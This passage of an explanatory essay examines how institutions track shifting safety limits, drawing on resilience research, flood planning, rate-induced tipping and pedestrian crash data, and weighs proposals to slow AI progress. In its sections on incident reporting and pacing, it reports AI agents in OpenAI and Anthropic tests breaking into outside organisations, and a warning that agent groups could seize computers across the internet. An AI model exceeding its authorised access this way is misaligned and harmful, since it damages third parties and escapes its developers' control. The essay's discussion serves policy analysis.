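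She also thinks it is dangerous to learn from success. When nothing bad happens for a long time, people conclude that the risk has fallen and become less careful, though the risk may be unchanged. This objection applies to the busy nights in Hollnagel's approach. Suppose a ward takes more patients than it should, and each month at that level carries a 5% chance of an avoidable death. The ward has a 54% chance of getting through a year without one (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54), and by then the staff may regard the higher number of patients as normal.

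Leveson's best evidence is the safety record of aviation. Aviation has eliminated many hazards through design, but it also collects reports from pilots and investigates accidents thoroughly, so we can't tell from the record how much each practice contributed. Leveson values investigations because they reveal where the designers' assumptions were wrong. She disagrees with people who learn from incidents mostly about whether design or investigation should come first.

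A hazard is easiest to design out when someone can describe the dangerous state precisely. If two tubes should never be connected, an engineer can make their fittings incompatible. Overload in a court is much harder to design out, because each filing may be legitimate and only the total does harm.

Leveson also gives a reason to distrust limits that planners calculate from an institution's parts, which is that safety depends on how the parts interact. A laboratory can analyse a blood sample correctly, and the patient can still suffer because the result never reached the doctor. Shortening the queue in an emergency department can cause trouble on the wards that receive its patients. A planner who knows the limits of the nurses, beds and machines may therefore overestimate what the whole hospital can bear, and an incident may be the first sign of the mistake.

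### Failures that nobody can repeat

Ale and colleagues complain that resilience places no real limit on what a society may have to bounce back from. Few people would find it acceptable for a motorway bridge to collapse, even though engineers can build another one and society is in a sense resilient to the loss. Engineers may also favour resilience because it saves them money. If they assume that someone will solve each problem when it arrives, they can skip analysing what might go wrong and adding the protection they might then find they need.

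People who favour resilience can fix part of this by deciding how much disruption they will accept, as UK regulators do with impact tolerances. But resilience then becomes a way of staying within a limit set in advance.

The harder problem is that learning by trial and error requires errors, which may kill people or destroy a company even when society as a whole recovers. Those who suffer are often not the ones who benefit from the lesson. A country can learn from small failures at a hundred hospitals, but it has only one central bank, and it would learn from that bank's failure only after the disaster had happened. Wildavsky's own exception would cover such cases, if people could agree on which they are.

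Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Such estimates of losses that nobody has experienced are useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, but they have the same weakness as a limit set in advance, because no experience has corrected them.

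### How quickly can people learn a moving limit?

Even when incidents are survivable, the limit changes only after people learn from them. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates what this depends on.

Suppose a court can decide about 1,000 cases a month before its judgments become unreliable, but nobody knows the figure. It has n incidents a month, such as a wrongful detention that happened because a judge was rushed. An investigator uses each incident to estimate the limit, and the estimate is typically wrong by a fraction s. Meanwhile the limit drifts steadily in one direction by a fraction d each month. If the court averages all the estimates from the last T months, then

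squared error = s²/(nT) + (dT/2)²

The first term comes from the imprecision of the estimates. The court has nT of them, and averaging makes the chance errors partly cancel. The second term comes from drift. The average estimate is T/2 months old, and the limit has moved by dT/2 since then. Looking further back makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is smallest at

T = (2s²/(nd²))^(1/3)

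With s = 20%, n = 5 and d = 2%, the best choice is to look back 3.4 months, and the typical error is about 6%, or 60 cases a month. The table shows what happens when the limit drifts faster or incidents become rarer. Its last column assumes that every report arrives three months late and that the court shortens its look-back period accordingly.

| Incidents | Drift per month | Best period to look back | Error with immediate reports | Error with reports three months late |
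|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a month | 2% | 3.4 months | 6% | 10% |
| 5 a month | 10% | 1.2 months | 10% | 35% |
| 1 every ten months | 2% | 12.6 months | 22% | 26% |

With immediate reports, a slowly drifting limit and rare incidents produce more than twice the error of a fast-drifting limit and frequent incidents. At the best T, the error is about 1.09 × (s²d/n)^(1/3), so drift and rarity affect it only through d/n, the distance the limit moves between incidents. Having a tenth as many incidents therefore increases the error as much as having ten times the drift. When incidents are rare, the court is in effect relying on its most recent one, since 12.6 months contain only 1.26 incidents on average.

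To keep a margin of twice the typical error, the court would have to leave about 12% of its capacity unused when incidents are frequent and drift is slow. When incidents are rare, it would have to leave 44% unused, which is more than most courts could spare.

Late reports add a fixed amount of drift that averaging cannot remove. If the limit drifts by 10% a month, it moves by 30% before the court hears anything, and the error more than triples. When incidents are rare and drift is slow, the same delay makes little difference because the court's information was already old.

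If investigators halved the error in each estimate, the court would gain as much accuracy as from four times as many incidents. This is a good reason to investigate a few accidents thoroughly, as aviation does.

The calculation overstates how well a court can learn from incidents in one important way. An incident usually shows that the load was above the limit that day, but not by how much, so a real estimate could be much worse than 20%. The calculation also understates what a court can learn, because a court that noticed a steady drift could allow for it, though this wouldn't help with a sudden change. Five incidents a month also means five people wrongly detained. As the court gets better at preventing incidents, it learns less about where its limit lies.

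UK finance is an extreme example. By 2024, no operational incident had materially affected financial stability, so n is zero and the formula gives no result.

### How fast AI is moving

The best-known measure of the pace of AI comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It estimates the length of tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later estimated a doubling time of about four months. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the recent trend is uncertain.

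Doubling every four months means growing by about 19% a month. Over the 3.4 months that the court looks back on in the mildest case, task length would grow by about 80%. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in June 2026 that AI capabilities were climbing exponentially while institutions moved at their usual pace.

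None of these figures can directly replace d in the formula. A model's ability to write longer programs doesn't make a court's judges 19% slower each month. Better AI is more likely to increase the load at first, by making filings easier to produce. It lowers the limit only if it changes the work itself, for example if judges have to spend longer checking whether evidence is real. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that both effects depend on how quickly people adopt AI, and that adoption is slower than the improvement in the models.

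They are probably right about the direction, but slow adoption is not reassuring if protection develops even more slowly. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is quickly becoming part of the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Attackers also don't have to wait for institutions to adopt AI. The drift that matters for a particular court or power company could therefore be well below 19% a month and still be too fast for someone who hears about incidents three months late.

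### From incident to report

Two cases from 2026 suggest that delays of this length are realistic. On 11–13 July, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack (Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). After a longer delay, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

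Older industries have more regular ways of reporting incidents. Leveson mentions the event reports that nuclear plants file with their regulator and the reporting systems for aviation safety, and she considers the equivalents in healthcare less complete and less rigorous. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan want the US government to build early warning systems and pass information quickly to the people who have to defend themselves. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which have support from people who otherwise disagree about AI.

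Faster reports from AI companies would still leave out much of what a court or hospital needs. The Hugging Face reports describe what the agents did, which helps people understand the load, but they don't show how many forged documents a court can check in a week or how long a hospital can work without its computers. Only the institutions under strain can supply that information.

Those institutions would also have to record safe outcomes along with failures. Ale and colleagues call this the denominator problem. If ten hospitals each report a death on a night when one nurse looked after eight patients, readers can't tell from the reports alone whether eight is dangerous. They also need to know how many nights with eight patients passed safely. If there were 20, eight looks dangerous, but if there were 20,000, the deaths may have had another cause.

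Recording near misses would also help with the rarity of failures. A ward might go years without a death that anyone can trace to understaffing, but it may come close to running out of nurses several times a month. If it recorded each of those nights, along with the patient numbers and what the staff did to cope, it could learn from them before anybody died. Exercises could add to this record. Its quality would still depend on the staff's willingness to admit that a night had nearly gone wrong.

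## The case for tracking a limit as it moves

A hospital that records its near misses can also track how their number changes. If it almost runs out of nurses on two nights in March, five in April and nine in May, its margin is shrinking, but it still has some time to act. This suggests a third way to treat limits. The hospital would keep its load below a limit calculated in advance, as a road engineer does. But it would expect the limit to change, so it would remeasure the limit every few months and keep the next improvement ready.

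The bank with the four-hour tolerance needed to track its limit as its payment volume grew. Four hours was sensible while it sent 60,000 payments an hour at the end of the month, but too lenient once it sent 80,000. Regulators do sometimes revise a limit when conditions change. After September 2001, US nuclear regulators revised their definition of the attack that power plants must be able to repel, but they did so in response to a shock rather than as part of a scheduled review.

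### Why margins shrink

Margins can shrink without anyone deciding to shrink them. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pictures an organisation moving within a space with three edges in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Beyond the first edge it goes bankrupt, beyond the second its staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the third its work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways of doing things to avoid overwork. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the third edge. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them up.

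People often don't notice that a limit has moved, because dangerous workplaces have several layers of protection. Suppose a nurse and a pharmacist both check every dose of a drug. On busy nights the nurse skips her check, and nothing happens because the pharmacist catches the errors. The pharmacy then loses a staff member and starts relying on the nurse. Each shortcut was safe while the other person was still checking. As Rasmussen points out, the boundary of safe behaviour for one person depends on what other people are doing, so it can move even when that person's work stays the same.

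Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. His diagram of the accident includes extra equipment added by a shipyard, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, pressure to save time and a transfer to a port with a different berth. People in separate departments made these decisions, and none of them could see how little margin the others had left.

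A larger margin may not solve the problem, because people adapt to it. Rasmussen gives radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. He would rather make the limit visible and let people practise working near it, which he thinks may be safer than demanding a large margin that wears away unnoticed. He compares this to a control system that, like a thermostat, measures what is happening and corrects it instead of following a plan made in advance. The comparison also implies a weakness: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

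Rasmussen's evidence comes mostly from accidents, including those at Bhopal and Chernobyl. An investigator who works backwards from a disaster will find pressure to save money in almost any organisation. To know how often the pressure leads to an accident, we would also need to study organisations under the same pressure that had no accidents. The mechanism is plausible, but a hospital can't use these cases to predict how quickly its margin will shrink.

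### Room to stretch

What happens at the limit also varies between institutions. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, uses "resilience" to mean a system's ability to extend what it does when a surprise takes it to the edge of what it can handle. He calls this graceful extensibility. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at the edge. Woods distinguishes his use of "resilience" from two common ones, the ability to rebound and the ability to absorb a wider range of disruptions.

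Two hospitals might each have 20 intensive-care beds. The first has no plan for a twenty-first patient. The second has given its recovery-room nurses some intensive-care training and has an agreement with a nearby hospital, so it can look after 26 patients for two days. The hospitals have the same limit if you count only beds, but a sudden outbreak would do much more damage in the first.

Woods (2018) adds that the ability to stretch has to exist before anyone needs it, and that it can grow or degrade over time. The second hospital should therefore track its reserve as well as its number of beds. If it calls in the recovery-room nurses every week, they will be tired when the outbreak comes, and some may have left. An accountant might also ask why the hospital pays to train nurses for beds they rarely staff. This is one of the pressures Rasmussen describes, and it removes the reserve first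 because nobody misses it on an ordinary day.

### A dike and what comes after it

Flood planners have a more developed method for managing a margin. In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change and sea level rise*, Kwadijk and colleagues (2010), working in the Netherlands, ask how much the sea can rise before the present defences no longer meet their objectives, and they call that point an adaptation tipping point. Planners used to start from a climate forecast and ask what defences it required. With the newer method, a new forecast changes the expected date of reaching the tipping point but not the tipping point itself.

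In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) add a way to plan what to do next. A planner lists the measures that could replace the current one when it is no longer enough, identifies which of them would rule out others later, and chooses signals that show when to switch.

A hypothetical town has a dike that meets the town's safety standard until the sea has risen by 60 cm, which is the threshold. The signal is the average sea level at the harbour gauge. The next measure is a storm-surge barrier, which has a lead time of 20 years for planning, funding and construction. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, the town must start on the barrier when the gauge shows a rise of 40 cm, because the remaining 20 cm will take 20 years. If the sea rises by 2 cm a year, the town must start at 20 cm.

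Now suppose the sea has risen by 30 cm at the slower speed, and then the speed doubles. The remaining 30 cm will take only 15 years, so the town is already five years late. A temporary wall that adds 10 cm to the dike would give it the missing five years, but the town also needs to have kept the land for the barrier free. Allowing houses there decades earlier might have looked harmless, but it would have ruled out the barrier.

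A court could plan in the same way. It might set a threshold of 1,000 cases a month, monitor the number of filings and the hours each one takes, and prepare a faster way of sorting cases, with extra clerks to run it, as its next measure. The flood planner has an easier job, though, because the sea changes slowly and a gauge in the harbour measures it directly.

### A race between load and limit

How long a margin lasts depends on how fast the load and the limit are both changing. Suppose an institution's limit is m times its load. If the load doubles every a months and the limit doubles every b months, the load reaches the limit after

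t = log₂(m) / (1/a − 1/b)

months, provided the load grows faster. The top of the fraction is the number of doublings the institution has to spare, and the bottom is the number it loses each month.

The table assumes that an institution's limit starts at four times its load, so the load could double twice before reaching the limit if the limit stayed fixed. It also assumes that the load doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates of the pace of AI progress, although no one has shown that the load on any institution grows that fast. The table shows how long the margin lasts, and how much longer it would last if the load stopped growing for six weeks while the limit kept changing.

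| What happens to the limit | Margin lasts | Time gained from a six-week halt in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 24 months | 6.9 months | 1.3 months |
| Stays the same | 8 months | 1.5 months |
| Doubles every 24 months | 9.6 months | 1.8 months |
| Doubles every 6 months | 24 months | 4.5 months |

Doubling an institution's capacity in two years is impressive by most standards, but it delays the point at which the load exceeds the limit by less than two months. Even if the limit doubles every six months, the load eventually overtakes it. To keep its margin permanently, the institution would have to increase its capacity as fast as the load grows.

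Slowing the load's growth extends the margin more than doubling the limit once. With a fixed limit, the margin would last 16 months if the load doubled every eight months, compared with eight months if it doubled every four. Doubling the limit once at the start would add only four months to the original eight. The last column also shows that a six-week halt in the load's growth adds three times as much time for the fastest-improving institution as for one that isn't improving, because the fastest improver keeps raising its limit during the halt.

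### When speed alone is the problem

The race assumes that an institution can handle any load below its limit, however quickly that load arrives. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) show mathematically why this can be wrong in *Tipping points in open systems*. They study tipping points in the climate, which are usually attributed to a condition crossing a critical value or to random shocks knocking a system out of a stable state. They add rate-induced tipping, in which a condition changes too fast for the system to follow.

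In the simplest case, an institution fails only because it adapts too slowly. Suppose a court has to keep its rules for checking evidence up to date with new kinds of forgery. Each month it closes a fifth of the gap between the rules it has and the rules it needs, but new forgeries widen the gap by five points. The gap settles at 25 points, because a fifth of 25 is five. If judgments become unreliable at a gap of 20 points, the court fails, even though it could have dealt with any of these forgeries if the forgers had stopped inventing new ones.

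In that version, the court catches up at the same proportional rate however far behind it falls. Ashwin and colleagues also study a system whose ability to recover weakens as it falls behind:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here x is the state of the system, λ is an outside condition and μ is a positive constant. For any fixed λ, the system has a stable resting point at x = −λ − √μ and a point of no return at x = −λ + √μ. If x is below the point of no return, it goes back to the resting point, and if x is above it, x grows without limit. Changing λ moves both points by the same amount, so they are always 2√μ apart. Someone who tested the system at several fixed values of λ would therefore find it equally safe each time.

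Now let λ rise steadily at a rate r. To follow the system as its resting point moves, write y = x + λ, which gives

dy/dt = y² − (μ − r)

The resting point is now at y = −√(μ − r) and the point of no return at y = +√(μ − r). The faster λ rises, the closer together they are. When r is three-quarters of μ, the distance between them is half what it is when λ is fixed. When r equals μ, they meet, and when r is greater than μ, neither exists. The system then escapes from every starting point, even though a stable state exists at every fixed value of λ.

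Just above the critical rate, a system can take a long time to run away. With μ = 1 and r = 1.1, a system that starts at its old resting point takes about nine units of time. For the first eight, it could still recover if λ stopped rising, because it hasn't yet passed the point of no return for a fixed λ. With r = 2, it could recover only during the first 1.6 units or so. Whether a pause in the rise of λ can save the system therefore depends on when the pause comes.

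A system already under strain can tolerate only slower change. If it starts halfway between y = 0 and the fixed-λ point of no return, the critical rate falls from μ to three-quarters of μ. By analogy, a court with a long backlog might fail at a pace of change that a court with no backlog could handle.

Nobody has fitted this equation to a court or a hospital, and Ashwin and colleagues apply their ideas to a simple model of the global climate. A government can't use the equation to work out what speed of change is dangerous. But the equation does show a gap in the kind of test that UK banks run, because a bank could pass at every level of load and still fail if the load changed faster than its staff could adjust. Anyone tracking an institution's limit would have to measure how quickly the institution adjusts after a change as well as how much load it can bear.

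### Using the time before a capability spreads

Some proposals for AI try to give institutions more time to raise their limits. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* made the general case in 2024 that society also has to adapt to advanced AI, because it gets harder to control which systems exist and who has them as more developers become able to build them. The paper compares its cycle of assessment and response to those climate planners use, but argues that AI is harder to adapt to, partly because AI may cause harm indirectly. A town knows when the sea has flooded it, but a court may not realise that AI is making its judgments worse.

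In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner argues that once one company has reached a level of capability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government trying to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists permanently would have to watch more and more people, and would still become less effective. Toner proposes using the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

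Her examples of preparation include helping infrastructure operators change their cybersecurity practices, stockpiling protective equipment and developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. Like the storm-surge barrier in the flood example, each takes time and has to be ready before the threshold, which here is the moment when a dangerous capability becomes widely available. The signals are tests of what the best models can do, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons.

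Governments and companies can lengthen a buffer by spotting a danger earlier or by delaying its arrival. Suppose a test in January shows that a private model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and a free model can do the same by September. The hospitals have eight months, but replacing their old software takes a year. If better forecasting gave them two more months of warning and the free model came out two months later, they would have just enough time.

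Staged release delays wide access to a powerful model. The developer first gives it to a small group, ideally people who defend computer systems, and makes it more widely available once they have prepared. Holding a model back entirely can also give people time to prepare. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic has also kept some newer models from general release until it has better safeguards against misuse.

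Four months would help a hospital that needs to install an update much more than one that has to replace its whole computer system. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best, which also suggests that many buffers are shorter than Toner's couple of years. Her figure is the time it takes before a capability can run on cheap hardware, and an attacker who can rent a larger computer doesn't have to wait for that.

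Controlling release also misses dangers that begin inside a company. A writer in Lawfare argues that some of the most serious future risks may come from a company's internal use of its models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, came from an OpenAI test. An adaptation buffer that started when OpenAI released the model wouldn't have helped Hugging Face.

### Slowing the load at its source

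In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposes slowing the load itself by having companies improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One reason is that AI has begun to speed up the development of the next AI, a process he calls recursive self-improvement. The other is the Hugging Face attack, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar motives could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet.

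Amodei proposes that AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend it on making their models safe. He saw little sense in earlier calls for a pause, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Similar reasoning applies to flood planning, where slowing sea-level rise is most useful when builders are ready to start on the barrier.

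NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four ways Amodei suggests using the time from a slowdown: improving operations inside AI companies, training models to behave safely, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. All four make the models less dangerous, which reduces the load on institutions but doesn't raise their limits, as giving a court more clerks would. Amodei mentions that society would also have more time for public debate, but he leaves the work of raising institutions' limits to others. If governments did that work during the slowdown, they would gain more from the extra time, as the fast improver does in the table.

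One part of the proposal comes close to adaptive planning. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence that it had specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. The length of the delay would depend on test results rather than a date chosen in advance.

Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues they found in its internal systems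 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

These measures are small next to the year or two that Amodei wanted. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the waiting periods into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, or AI far beyond human abilities, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. That reason doesn't depend on the exact figures, which come from one speculative model of how AI will develop.

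The six-week delay would push later progress back once without slowing it afterwards. A waiting period for every new model could slow progress itself, which matters more if institutions are failing because they can't keep up. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If nobody used that help, and the load on institutions grew proportionally more slowly, a margin of eight months might last nearly 16. A two-week wait would gain only a little of that extra time.

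Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei defends the six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that it is a large sacrifice for Anthropic. But the size of that sacrifice doesn't help a court, which needs much longer than six weeks to train a clerk.

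Others reject managing the speed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, but after the second essay he thinks 85 is closer. Häggström himself wants to stop the car. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that US congressman Greg Casar wants a law against AI too powerful for humans to control. Their objection is strongest where nobody knows where the limit is and nobody could recover from crossing it. There is more reason to slow down and keep watching where the limit is visible or crossing it would do little damage. This is often true of hospitals and courts, which can be overloaded for a night or a month and recover.

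### Acting before the margin is gone

The most practical objection to tracking is that people may respond too slowly. The court that can decide 1,000 cases a month needs 19 months to respond to a rise in filings: one to count them, three more to be confident that the rise isn't chance, six to get the money, and nine to recruit and train clerks. If filings double every four months and the limit stays at 1,000, the court has to start this process when it receives about 37 cases a month, less than 4% of what it can handle. No finance ministry would pay for extra clerks at that point.

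Preparation can bring the starting point much closer to the limit:

| What the court has prepared | Time to respond | Monthly filings at which it must start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 months | 37 |
| Money that a trigger releases after one month's count | 10 months | 177 |
| The same trigger, and reserve clerks who can start within two months | 3 months | 595 |

Most of the improvement comes from making decisions before the rise begins. The reserve clerks give the court the ability to stretch that Woods describes. But a trigger based on one month's count will sometimes go off by chance, as the air traffic alerts did. Waiting three more months would avoid many false alarms, but filings could grow by 68% in that time.

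Governments usually decide more slowly than this. Rasmussen cites an estimate that US regulators typically needed 6 to 10 years to develop detailed safety rules. One response was the "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards but doesn't list them. A general duty can cover a new danger as soon as people recognise it. But it leaves the company to decide what to do, and Rasmussen reports public concern that such rules are too loose and hard to enforce.

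The 2026 proposals face the same problem. In September Amodei suggested that AI companies agree on voluntary standards while legislators work on a law, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he also thinks companies may need limited exemptions from antitrust law to cooperate on safety, so even voluntary standards, the faster route, may have to wait for the government.

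Voluntary measures are also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training the next model, and nobody outside will see when training starts. Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators, and METR agreed to do this work for Anthropic in October. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but thinks AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, evaluators can't yet measure the pace of development well.

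Toner admits that fast progress could defeat her plan too. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

Some lead times will also stay long whatever a government decides in advance. It can approve the money for intensive-care nurses today and set a trigger that nobody has to debate, but a new nurse still takes years to train. If a hospital's margin will run out before new nurses qualify, measuring it perfectly will let the hospital predict the shortage but not train nurses in time to prevent it. The hospital would already need a larger reserve of nurses, or a load that grows more slowly.

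## How fixed the human limit is

To design for the human body, a road engineer has to convert the strength of bone into a speed, which takes crash records, statistical models and assumptions about cars. All of these have changed a good deal since Tingvall and Haworth published their table in 1999. The body is therefore harder to design for than it looks when compared with a hospital, which can lose its margin in a few months.

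Their speeds didn't come from a measured curve. In *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle* (2023), Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, including Tingvall, describe the speeds as aspirations and say that nobody had the data to check them at the time. Later attempts to test them failed because crash records often didn't include speeds and because some car models protect people much better than others.

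### From crashes to a curve

Nobody can work out the chance of dying at 50 km/h from the strength of a skull alone, so researchers estimate it from people whom cars have hit. Rosén and Sander, in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, restate a curve they published in 2009. It rests on 490 German crashes from 1999 to 2007 in which the front of a car hit someone aged 15 or over. Thirty-six of these pedestrians died. Rosén and Sander assumed that the risk of death follows an S-shaped curve,

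P(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a − bv))

where v is the impact speed in km/h, a sets the height of the curve and b its steepness. The best fit was a = −6.9 and b = 0.090. That works out at a 1.5% risk of death at 30 km/h, 8% at 50 and 57% at 80.

The S-shape is a modelling choice. Martin and Wu, in *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2018), modelled French crashes with a different formula and got a better fit using the square of the speed, which is proportional to the energy of the collision. Rosén and Sander's curve has no sharp threshold between safe and dangerous speeds.

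The speeds are estimates too. Investigators go to the scene, look for brake marks and the place where the car stopped, and calculate

v = √(2rd)

where r is the rate at which the car slowed and d is the distance it took. A car that braked at 7 m/s² for 14 metres after hitting someone was travelling at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. About 85% of the German reconstructions use braking distance, and in fewer than 5% the investigators have to rely mainly on witnesses.

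Rosén and Sander think the typical random error is no more than about 15% of the speed. Random error flattens the curve, so to estimate the effect they added more error to their data, observed how the curve changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. They conclude that their curve is reliable up to 50 km/h and probably a little too low above that, though they admit that their error figures come mostly from experience and common sense.

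For people inside cars, researchers can often use on-board crash recorders, which log how the car slows during the collision. Researchers can get the car's change of velocity from this data even when there are no brake marks.

In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobility robot into an adult dummy and a child dummy and converted the forces into probabilities of injury. At 11 km/h, with a rider on board, the robot compressed the child dummy's chest enough to imply a 51% chance of serious injury. For the adult, the estimated chance of a broken shin was 33%.

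Researchers have based these conversions mostly on tests of cadavers, which they can load until a bone breaks, and of volunteers, whom they expose only to forces too mild to injure anyone. Paez-Granados and Billard warn that valid injury data for young children are scarce, so the 51% figure is less certain than it looks.

Tolerance design therefore also depends on past injuries, but they need not have happened at the site. An engineer in Sweden can use what investigators learned from crashes in Dresden and Hanover.

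### Why the pedestrian figures fell

The older estimates of pedestrian death rates were much higher. In a study of Toronto, *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, Fridman, Ling and colleagues (2020) repeat the older figures, which imply that about 10% of pedestrians die when struck at 30 km/h and more than 80% at 50 km/h. In the same paragraph, they cite a newer estimate that only 5% die at 30 km/h.

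*The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) provides the newer estimate. It combines 15 studies covering 36,138 pedestrians and estimates the risk of death as 5% at 30 km/h, 13% at 40 km/h and 29% at 50 km/h.

Much of the fall came from correcting a bias in the crash data. Investigators nearly always record a death, but a pedestrian who is only bruised may not report the crash. Rosén, Stigson and Sander report in *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk* that every paper from before 2000 used data with a large bias towards severe and fatal injuries.

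Suppose cars hit 1,000 pedestrians at 50 km/h and 80 of them die. If investigators record every death but only one survivor in ten, their files contain 80 deaths and 92 survivors, and the risk of death appears to be 47% instead of 8%. Researchers can correct this by counting each recorded survivor ten times, if they know from national statistics how many survivors are missing.

Better cars and emergency care could also have lowered the risk, but most of the change was probably in the estimate. Rosén and Sander cite a 2001 analysis that allowed for the bias in British crashes from the 1960s and 1970s and also put the risk at 50 km/h at roughly 10%.

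Survivors missing from the data can't explain the whole difference, though. If investigators miss the same share of survivors at every speed, they overstate the odds of death by the same factor throughout, and the proportional increase between speeds stays the same. Between 30 and 50 km/h, the odds grow at least 36-fold in the older figures, from one death for every nine survivors to four deaths for every survivor, but only sixfold on Rosén and Sander's curve. The older curve was too steep as well as too high, and the steepness must have had another cause.

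The newer studies also disagree, since 29% is more than three times 8%. Hussain and colleagues doubt that correcting for missing survivors matters much. Each extra km/h raised the odds of death by about 11% across all their studies, and by 9% across only those that had made the correction. But this comparison tests the steepness of the curve, and missing survivors mainly change its height. Most of the 15 studies had made no correction, so the 29% could easily be too high. Hussain and colleagues do rightly point out that national statistics don't record impact speeds, so nobody can be sure that the corrections use the right weights.

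It would be wrong to read either result as a case for faster traffic near pedestrians.

Even on the lower curve, a pedestrian is more than five times as likely to die at 50 km/h as at 30. Vision Zero also aims to prevent serious injuries, which begin at lower speeds. In *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), Tefft corrected American data for the same bias and found a 10% risk of severe injury at 17.1 mph, or about 28 km/h. So 30 km/h remained a sensible limit for streets with pedestrians, even though the estimated risk of death at 50 km/h fell by a factor of three to ten.

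The revision matters more for faster roads. On Rosén and Sander's curve, braking from 80 to 60 km/h before impact cuts the risk of death from 57% to 18%. Older studies implied that hardly anyone survives being hit at more than 60 km/h, so the same braking would have seemed almost pointless.

### One limit for many bodies

Even if every person had an exact limit, the injury-risk curve for the whole population would still rise gradually. If ten pedestrians had limits spread evenly from 32 to 68 km/h, a car would seriously injure one of them at 35 km/h and five at 50 km/h. Accepting a 10% risk may therefore mean accepting a small risk for everybody or near-certain injury for the frailest tenth, because the average is the same in both cases.

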